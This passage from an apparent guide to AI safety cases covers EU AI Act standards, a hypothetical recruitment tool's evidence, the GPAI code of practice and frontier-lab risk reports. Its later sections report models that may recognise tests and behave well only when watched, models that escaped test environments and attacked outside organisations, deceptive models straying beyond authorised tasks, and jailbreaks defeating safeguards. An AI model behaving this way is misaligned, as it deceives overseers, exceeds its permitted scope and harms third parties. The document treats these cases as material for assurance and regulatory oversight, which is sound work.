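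Planning updates in advance could help with the legal problem they raise, because a change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. The ranking tool's provider might plan to retrain the scoring model every three months on new job descriptions, and release the retrained model only if it passes the same bias tests. A description such as "we will improve the model from time to time" would be too vague to serve as a plan. It is doubtful whether the plan could cover a language model that the supplier has not built yet, since the provider cannot test it.

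*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Denney, Pai and Habli, goes further by proposing that a case be revised throughout a system's life as operational data come in. It uses an example from aviation. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a partly automated system that links claims to safety performance indicators, measurements that warn when a claim may no longer hold. They demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

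A demonstration on a template can show that the links work, but not that a company would keep them up to date for years or that the warnings would come early enough. The indicators are still worth copying on a small scale. The ranking tool's provider could track how many CVs the tool fails to read and how often recruiters overrule it, then reopen the relevant module if either figure moves outside a set range. A fall in overruling should also count as a warning, because recruiters may have stopped checking.

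### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is the first chance to see how moving from a draft to a cited standard works. In the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act rather than customer satisfaction. The draft covers the provider's compliance strategy, its managers' duties, staff competence, design and testing, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, and reviews of the whole system.

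Several of its requirements fit the layout described above. The provider must turn legal requirements into requirements for its AI system that are specific, complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. Its test plans must include numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting results. The provider must also be able to identify each version of the system and link it to the right documentation.

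Clause 4.4.3 comes close to requiring the mapping table. The provider must document which of the Act's essential requirements it meets through cited standards or common specifications. If it uses another standard or its own solution, or if a cited standard has restrictions, it must list what remains uncovered and "document and justify the measures used". The provider also needs objective evidence that it meets each requirement. The record of gaps is therefore useful even after most standards are available.

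The draft also contains duties that a company focused on testing might miss. A provider must report most serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, but has only ten days for a death and two for an incident involving critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so if the ranking tool turned out to discriminate unlawfully, the provider might have 15 days to report it, though it could submit an incomplete report first.

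### What changed between the draft and the published standard

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard on 30 July 2026. Public sources show only a few differences from the draft:

| Point | October 2025 draft | Published standard |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in the scope | Definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement | Definition, implementation and maintenance |
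| Intended users | Organisations that provide AI systems | The same organisations, but primarily those with high-risk systems |
| Sector | Not specified in the scope | Not specific to any sector |

The iTeh Standards entry and EVS (2026), the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, give the same final scope. The removal of "improvement" could reflect a change in the requirements, since the draft required providers to "continually improve" their system, or it could be an edit to the scope alone. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's product page, still mentions improvement in its summary. Its list of topics closely follows the draft's headings, which suggests that the final standard kept the draft's structure, although BSI may have based part of the page on the older text.

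A company that wrote a procedure for continual improvement from the draft has lost little, because the procedure is useful whatever the final standard requires. More importantly, the company needs the published text to check whether the clauses that support its legal claims still exist with the same numbers and wording. EVS sells the text for €32.24, far less than DIN charges for the draft on risk management, so comparing prices between national bodies is worthwhile.

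CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act eleven weeks before the Commission cited it. The mapping table should therefore record the publication and citation dates separately.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not transfer

Some companies already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 differs in content from the final standard. According to Smith, the rules for harmonised standards do not let the provider make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from ISO/IEC 42001's list of controls. A company could have chosen its controls sensibly for its own aims and still left out something the Act requires.

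An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's headings to those of ISO/IEC 42001. It shows counterparts for leadership, planning, support and performance evaluation, but not for the strategy for complying with the law or the chapter on operation and control. That chapter contains the rules on suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

A certified company does not necessarily have to start again where a row is empty. The same chapter's rules on recording faults in the quality system are identical to part of ISO/IEC 42001. A filled row shows only that two chapters cover similar subjects. For example, both standards have a chapter on planning, but according to the draft, its quality objectives are based on different criteria because its purpose is regulatory.

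BSI advises companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 to work from the mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. A certified provider would therefore keep its training records, management reviews and corrective action forms, and check each against EN 18286. It would probably have to write a compliance strategy and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The certificate can go in the file, with its date and scope, as background evidence that an outsider has examined the company's management.

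### What to do when the Commission cites a standard

The move to a cited standard has seven steps:

1. Obtain the published standard and the Commission decision that cites it.
2. Read Annex ZA and copy the relevant rows into the mapping table.
3. Mark each legal requirement as covered, covered on a condition, or not covered.
4. Check the decision for restrictions.
5. Compare the existing evidence with each relevant clause and list the gaps.
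6. Redo or add evidence where the gaps require it.
7. Revise the declaration of conformity, the provider's signed statement that the system meets the Act.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the decision for EN 18286 is Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The public catalogue entries do not include the final Annex ZA, so the table below uses the October 2025 version. A provider should check each row against the published standard before relying on it.

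| Requirement of the Act | Clause in the draft | Coverage | What the ranking tool's provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | 8.7.1 | Covered | Technical documentation for each version |
| Article 17(1)(a), strategy for compliance | 4.4 and parts of 9.3 | Covered | A strategy and a procedure for managing changes |
| Article 17(1)(d), testing | 8.4 | Covered | Test plans with limits set in advance |
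| Article 17(1)(e), technical specifications | 4.4 | Covered | The mapping table and reasons for its own solutions |
| Article 17(1)(g), risk management | 8.1 | Covered on a condition | A risk management system that meets Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(i), serious incidents | 9.5 | Covered | A reporting procedure with deadlines |
| Article 17(2), proportionality | None | Not covered | Reasons for any simplification |
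| Article 72, monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Covered | A monitoring plan |

The remaining points of Article 17(1) also have matching clauses, but Article 17(3) and (4) do not appear in the table. These paragraphs let companies that already have quality systems under other EU laws, including banks, build on those systems. They are mostly irrelevant to the ranking tool, but the gap on proportionality matters. If a company with thirty employees simplifies a procedure, it cannot rely on the presumption to show that the simplification was proportionate.

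Two of the covered rows offer less protection than they seem to. The draft's Annex ZA covers the duty in Article 11(1) to draw up the documentation, but not the duty to ensure that it demonstrates compliance. For risk management, the presumption of conformity depends on a system that satisfies Article 9, and no cited standard exists for that article yet. Following EN 18286 therefore gives the provider a place to document its risk analysis, but little help in defending the conclusions.

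Only the normative clauses, which contain the requirements, can support the presumption. The draft's advice on consulting affected people is in an informative annex, so following it brings no legal advantage. But the draft says that for some systems, such as those used in recruitment, consulting workers and their representatives is "essential" to find out which effects to investigate. The provider therefore has a good reason to consult them whatever Annex ZA covers.

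The dates also matter for the declaration. The European Commission confirmed in a 2026 decision on standards under a different product law that the presumption starts on the day it publishes the reference. A declaration that relies on EN 18286 should name the published edition and be dated 14 October 2026 or later. If the provider applies only some clauses, the technical documentation should say which ones. For a tool that goes on sale under the high-risk rules in December 2027, the provider can prepare this entry now and sign the declaration when the rest of the case is ready.

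### What happened when the Commission restricted a standard

The cybersecurity standards for radio equipment show why the provider has to read the Commission's decision citing a standard as well as the standard itself. The three parts of the EN 18031 series cover devices that connect to the internet, devices that process personal data, and devices that handle money. In January 2025 the Commission cited all three with restrictions in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138. The new cybersecurity requirements were due to apply about six months later, on 1 August.

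The standards allowed some products to let users go without a password, but the Commission denied the presumption of conformity to any product that did so. Other restrictions dealt with parents' control over toys and childcare devices, and with the security of updates on devices that handle money. The explanatory sections of the standards, headed "rationale" and "guidance", gave no presumption either.

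Each manufacturer then had to work out whether a restriction affected its product. A company whose smart speaker already required a password could follow the standard and assess the product itself. If users could skip the password, the company had to change the design or pay a notified body to examine the speaker. Changing the design could be cheaper for software but harder for a device without a screen or keyboard, and any change had to be ready before August.

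A manufacturer with a good mapping table could quickly find the affected products by searching for the restricted clauses, while one that had recorded only "complies with EN 18031" would have had to re-examine every product.

The ranking tool's provider would face a milder version of this problem, because it would not have to use a notified body if the standard were restricted. Suppose the Commission cited the bias standard but excluded a clause that let providers test gender and disability separately. The provider would lose the presumption for that part and would have to describe its own solution, perhaps with a test for women with disabilities. It can prepare by keeping the results for each combination of groups, even if the draft does not require them.

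### Moving the ranking tool's evidence

Suppose that by autumn 2027 the Commission has cited the standards on risk management, logging and bias, and that they are unusually specific. The limit for wrongful rejections falls from 2% to 1%, and the limit for the effect of gender or disability in the paired test falls from 2 percentage points to 1.5. All these details are invented. The table compares how these standards and a change of language model would each affect twelve items of evidence.

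| Evidence | If the limits tighten | If the language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement of purpose and version | Re-label | Update |
| 2. Risk analysis | Re-label after checking for missing hazards | Review |
| 3. Test with paired applications | Re-run for disability | Re-run |
| 4. Test for wrongful rejections | Keep for three groups, re-run for one | Re-run for all groups |
| 5. Dated record of the original limits | Keep, and add the new limits | Keep |
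| 6. Measurements of recruiters' own errors | Keep | Keep |
| 7. Trial in which recruiters correct rankings | Keep | Re-run if the tool makes different mistakes |
| 8. Test of CV reading | Keep if the errors fit within the new total | Re-run |
| 9. Notes from consultations | Re-label | Keep |
| 10. Supplier agreement and model record | Re-label | Update |
| 11. Test of the logs | Re-label if the required fields are the same | Repeat briefly |
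| 12. Quality management procedures | Re-label | Keep |

Under the tighter limits, four items need no change, six need new labels and two need new tests. To re-label an item, the provider checks that the evidence satisfies the new clause, then changes the reference in the mapping table. The original test report keeps its date and wording.

The wrongful rejection test is an example of an item that can partly carry over to the final standard. If the tool made one error among women with disabilities and none in the other three groups, only the group with the error needs a new test, with new cases.

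The paired test is less obvious, because the measured difference was 1.3 points and the new limit is 1.5. Suppose that 2,000 of the 4,000 pairs tested disability. Adding a sign of disability pushed 33 applicants off the shortlist and moved 7 onto it, a net loss of 26, or 1.3%. With b as the number who lost a place, c as the number who gained one and n as the number of pairs, an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence is:

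(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives about 1.8 points, so the old result supports the two-point limit but not the new one. If the same pattern continued, the provider would need about 13,400 disability pairs to bring the upper bound down to 1.5 points. Even then, a tool with a true difference of 1.3 points would pass only about half the time.

Retraining the scoring model to reduce the difference would help disabled applicants more than running a huge test and hoping for a good result. The provider may be tempted to run the huge test because the pairs are synthetic and easy to generate. If it retrains the model, it would have to redo the tests for bias and wrongful rejections, and perhaps the recruiters' trial. It could keep the test of CV reading, since retraining would not change that module.

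Much of the expensive work would also still be usable after the retraining. Recruiters have already judged which applicants are qualified, and those judgements do not depend on the tool. The provider can test the new model on the same applicants in the three groups that passed, as long as it never used their data to train the model or choose between versions. It should therefore keep that data away from the engineers who train the model, starting with the first test in January 2027.

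## Documenting frontier models under codes and company frameworks

The company that supplies the ranking tool's language model must also make a safety argument, and it has even less to measure that argument against. Its product is a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, and the AI Act covers such models in a separate part. No harmonised standard for them exists, even in draft. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, rely instead on an EU code of practice, two American state laws and safety frameworks that they write themselves.

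They also have less time. The ranking tool's provider has until December 2027 to prepare, but the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears with the code's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

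### Which rules apply

| Source | State in early December 2026 | Main documents | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are enforceable | A framework and a report on each model | The developer, with reasons |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published framework and a report with each new model | The developer |
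| New York's RAISE Act | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | The developer |
| Company frameworks | In use and often revised | Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger | The developer |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition gives no probability above which a developer must withhold a model.

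New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

A developer can cover several of these rules with one framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical company. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code, but also on SB 53 and the common elements of existing company policies.

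Those company policies came before the code and the state laws, which reflect them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

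### What the code's safety chapter requires

A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to writing two main documents. The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models, and the model report applies that method to a particular model.

The framework must contain the company's criteria for accepting risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimates of when its models will reach the next level. The company must check the framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

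The criteria are normally "tiers", levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. Tiers are required for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. The company must then justify why its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

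The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do, users can get around safeguards, and a model can improve after the assessment. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with the problem.

The code lets each company decide where to place its tiers and how wide to make the margin. One developer could place a tier where a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, and another where the chance rises tenfold. Both tiers would be measurable. The AI Office could ask either company for better reasons, but the code contains no number it could cite.

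The model report is closer to a safety case than the technical documentation for high-risk systems, because it has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion:

| Part of the safety case | Where the code asks for it |
|---|---|
| Context | The model's versions, abilities and expected uses (Measure 7.1) |
| Top claim and argument | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable (7.2) |
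| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (7.2) |
| Evidence | Test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test (7.3) |
| Assumptions | Assumptions about how people will use the model (7.3) |
| Acceptance criteria | Tiers and the safety margin (4.1) |
| Outside review | Reports by independent evaluators, or reasons for not using any (7.4) |

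The random samples are a useful safeguard. Without them, a developer could pick five impressive refusals out of a thousand attempts, and a reader could not tell.

The company must give the AI Office the full report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding but need not include the test results. The AI Office could therefore have the company's argument but little of the evidence for it during the first three weeks after a release. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

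Companies must also update the report when something undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a large change in the model's abilities. They must normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

### Who is responsible for the risk

Under Measure 8.1, the company must allocate four responsibilities. Typically, a committee of the board oversees risk management, while the executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those executives. An internal audit team tells the board whether the arrangement works.

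The code presumes that a company meets this measure if it follows a detailed version of that model. The executive who does the monitoring must not also run research or product development. Someone responsible for a launch date has a reason to find the risks acceptable.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a checklist for it. A company can easily draw an organisation chart, so a good model report should also describe what happened in practice, such as whether the monitoring executive objected to the release and who, if anyone, overruled the objection.

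### What signing gives a developer

Under the European Union's amending law, codes of practice have "limited" legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers should still be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed this code positively in August 2025. The amending law also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a binding act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment.

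A developer can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but adherence does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission, as following a cited standard would.

The practical benefits of signing the code are larger than the legal one. The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and model access. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, so a company that refuses to sign still has to explain its measures in the code's terms.

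In summer 2025, Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and when the code changes they can choose whether to sign the new version. Their duties under the Act stay the same whatever they decide.

None of this helps the ranking tool's provider much with its own safety case. The code lists discrimination among the risks developers should consider, but not among the four they must always assess. A supplier could write an excellent model report on weapons and cyberattacks without testing how the model handles the CV of someone with a disability.

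### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

The simplest safety argument for a frontier model is that it cannot do the dangerous thing, even for someone who tries hard to make it. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped to develop a template for this "inability" argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cyberattacks in four steps:

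1. List the ways in which the model could increase the risk, such as helping a novice to break into a company's network.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each of these.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets and how many attempts.
4. Compare the results with the level of ability that would make the risk unacceptable.

Every step can fail. The list may leave out a route to harm, or the test tasks may be harder than the real ones. The developers may also elicit less of the model's ability than a determined attacker would, for example because they gave it too little time. The code therefore requires companies to describe how they elicited a model's abilities as well as how it scored.

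The number of attempts deserves particular attention. Suppose that a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a set of tasks. The calculation behind the ranking tool's sample sizes puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 4.9%, with 95% confidence. That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 4.9%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success:

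1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 0.63

The developer would need about 570 consecutive failures to show that the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is at most 10%. A claim of inability should therefore state how many attempts it covers.

Inability arguments also stop working once a model acquires the ability in question, and the developer then needs another argument. Better tools or further training can give an existing model that ability.

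### Arguing that safeguards reduce misuse enough

The usual replacement is the argument that the model has the ability, but safeguards make it too hard to misuse. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and limiting who can use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which also involved researchers from the UK institute, sets out this argument for a hypothetical developer.

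The developer first pays experts to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort the attacks take. It then uses this measurement in a threat model to estimate how many people would try to misuse the AI system, how many would give up and how much harm the rest could do. After release, the developer keeps testing and updates the estimates as attackers find new methods.

An example with invented figures shows why the last step matters. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to use a model for a serious attack, and that one would succeed if there were no safeguards. If safeguards make 90% of them give up, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. Then someone publishes a "jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, and the developer takes ten days to fix it. The expected number for that year becomes:

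0.1 × 355/365 + 1 × 10/365 ≈ 0.125

Ten days without working safeguards raise the year's risk by about a quarter, even if the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. The safety case therefore needs a claim about how quickly the developer responds, with evidence such as records of past repairs.

The weakest numbers in this argument are usually those about people. A developer can measure how long experts take to defeat a filter, but it can only estimate how many criminals would keep trying for that long. The developer should show how the conclusion changes if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

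### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the closest things to a published safety case for a frontier model. Anthropic develops the Claude models. One section of the report deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. It builds its argument from eight numbered claims:

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
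| 1. The models have strong hidden abilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. The models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
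| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the problem in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against general, undiscovered misalignment than in those against the other problems. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

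Four sub-claims support claim 3. Anthropic describes general misalignment as "unlikely" based on either experience with earlier models or direct tests of these models' behaviour. It describes it as only "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately bad training processes or the way it trained these models. None of the four justifies "very unlikely" alone, so the argument has to combine them.

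Combining lines of evidence adds less if they could fail for the same reason. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, that two checks would each miss the problem 30% of the time, and that neither check raises false alarms. If the misses are independent, both checks would miss the problem 9% of the time, and passing both lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If the same weakness causes both misses, the second check adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 7%, the same as after passing one check.

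Anthropic lists four limitations that would be defeaters in a safety case. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested could pass many different tests. The others are that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic thinks, that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that some situation-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

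The argument also had to account for new incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of such incidents.

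This is how a safety case should work, since the claim changed when new evidence weakened it. But Anthropic still released the September models. An outsider would want to know what estimate would have stopped the release, and how far "low" is from that estimate.

### What the outside reviewers could see

The report includes a review by Claude, but this is not independent evidence because the argument is about whether models like Claude can be trusted. METR reviewed two sections externally, under different terms.

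Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. This is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto could block unfavourable ones.

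METR had much more access for the section on automated research and development, including to extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

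A company and its reviewer can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about how a threshold applies. This matters because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research, so an assessor needs to check which version applied to the models on that date.

### Different arguments for two forms of one model

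Anthropic's September system card covers a single model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

For chemical and biological weapons, the system card combines an argument from safeguards with an argument from inability. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1. Anthropic can therefore no longer claim inability at that level and relies on safeguards instead. At the next level, CB-2, a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that this model falls short of CB-2.

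The safeguards on Fable are no evidence that Mythos is safe, because Mythos users face fewer of them. The case for Mythos depends more on whether Anthropic vets its users well, protects their accounts and notices misuse. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have focused on standard releases and covered such programmes for trusted users less consistently. A complete safety case would have a separate claim for each form of the model.

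Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) also mentions that the company recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for access. A vetting process that worked for a few well-known laboratories might not work for hundreds of small firms, so the company needs new evidence that its vetting works as more organisations gain access.

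METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. These observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the announcement, and concern a particular snapshot of the model. The safety case therefore has to show that any later changes do not affect the result.

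In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reports that OpenAI also set out in July 2026 how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the code's requirements. Such a document can help the AI Office find the relevant measures, but it is closer to a compliance case than to a safety case.

### Whether self-set criteria bind

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is the best recent evidence that a company's own criteria can stop a release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), named deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks among the problems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

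Giving up a planned release is a sacrifice, so the standards had some force. But a model that deceives its users is a poor product, and OpenAI might have held it back even without a safety rule. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The standards would face a harder test with a model that customers wanted, that competitors were about to match, and that mainly put people other than its users at risk.

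Some people who worked at these companies doubt that the rules are strong enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

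Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he knew how OpenAI wrote its reports. But it is one person's judgement of the company's culture, and does not show that OpenAI broke a particular criterion. The GPT-6.1 decision and his criticism could both be right, since a company can enforce its rules in a clear case and neglect them in others. Staff who know of a specific breach can now report it confidentially to the AI Office.

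The law also gives some force to criteria that developers set for themselves. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that quietly breaks a rule therefore risks a fine, but it can avoid that risk by publicly weakening the rule beforehand. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

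The EU can impose larger penalties of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. It first used the new powers in August 2026, when the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, a Commission spokesman pointed out that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

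In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents, and in November it asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are central to a safety case because they concern whether the companies revised their claims after contrary evidence appeared.

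Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. Information requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and the Act's exemption for research is a legal obstacle because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

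The code is clearer on this point because its signatories promise to manage systemic risk during development as well as after release. But the promise is voluntary, so if the research exemption covers the incidents, a company could have broken that promise without violating the Act.

Even if the Commission has the power to act, it needs something to measure companies against. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that come partly from the companies themselves. It proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what "safe" means and when a company stops testing. This would make two companies' criteria easier to compare, though it would not make a lenient criterion stricter.

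An open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk, independent verification and safety evidence before release among the gaps in regulation. Defining acceptable risk is a separate problem from verification, which can reveal a false test result but cannot settle whether an accurate one is good enough.

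The code already gives the AI Office one way to check whether a company changed its criteria to suit its test results. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. The AI Office can compare that copy with the later model report. If the company raised a tier after its tests but before finalising the framework, the record of changes should show when and why, and the AI Office can ask for the test dates.

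## Judging a safety case without a standard

When a cited standard exists, a reader can check a safety case against the standard's clauses. The ranking tool has no such standard, so anyone judging its case has to assess the argument itself. Those readers may include the logistics firm that buys the tool, a reviewer inside the provider's company and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. For some biometric systems, they also include a notified body.

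### What each reader can demand and decide

| Reader | What they can demand | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The instructions for use, and anything else the contract provides | Whether to buy and use the tool |
| Internal reviewer | Whatever the company's managers allow | Whether to recommend release |
| Notified body | The technical documentation and quality system records | Whether to issue a certificate, and later whether to suspend or withdraw it |
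| Market surveillance authority | All documents needed to demonstrate conformity, and any logs the provider controls | Whether the provider must correct the tool or take it off the market |

The deployer has the weakest legal position. Article 21 gives authorities a right to the provider's documents, but the Act gives ordinary customers no equivalent right. The logistics firm should therefore ask for the safety case before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. It should also ask for notice of any change to the language model and permission to run its own tests.

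The firm may have no one who can judge the answer. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* argues that goal-based regimes need "intelligent customers", who understand what affects an assessor's confidence, such as the novelty of the argument and the experience of the people involved. A parcel firm could share the cost of an outside reviewer with the provider's other customers.

An internal reviewer can see more than a customer but may be easier to ignore. If the managing director releases the tool against the reviewer's advice, the file should contain both the objection and the director's reasons for overruling it.

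The market surveillance authority does not approve the ranking tool before sale, so it will probably first read the case after a complaint or an incident. It can also obtain information that the provider could not. If it cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model, the amended Act lets it ask the AI Office for help, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents through the authority, so a rejected applicant's complaint could lead one of them to examine the provider's bias test.

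### A review procedure

All these readers can use the same six steps, in the order below. A reviewer who starts with the test results may spend days checking evidence for a claim that does not cover how the employer uses the tool.

#### 1. Restate the top claim

The reviewer writes down the claim in their own words, including the version, the users, the decisions it covers and the level of risk it allows. For the ranking tool, the reviewer should be able to restate "acceptably safe" as the two-point limit on the effect of gender or disability and the 2% limit on wrongful rejections. If the reviewer cannot name a result that would prove the claim false, they should return the case to its author.

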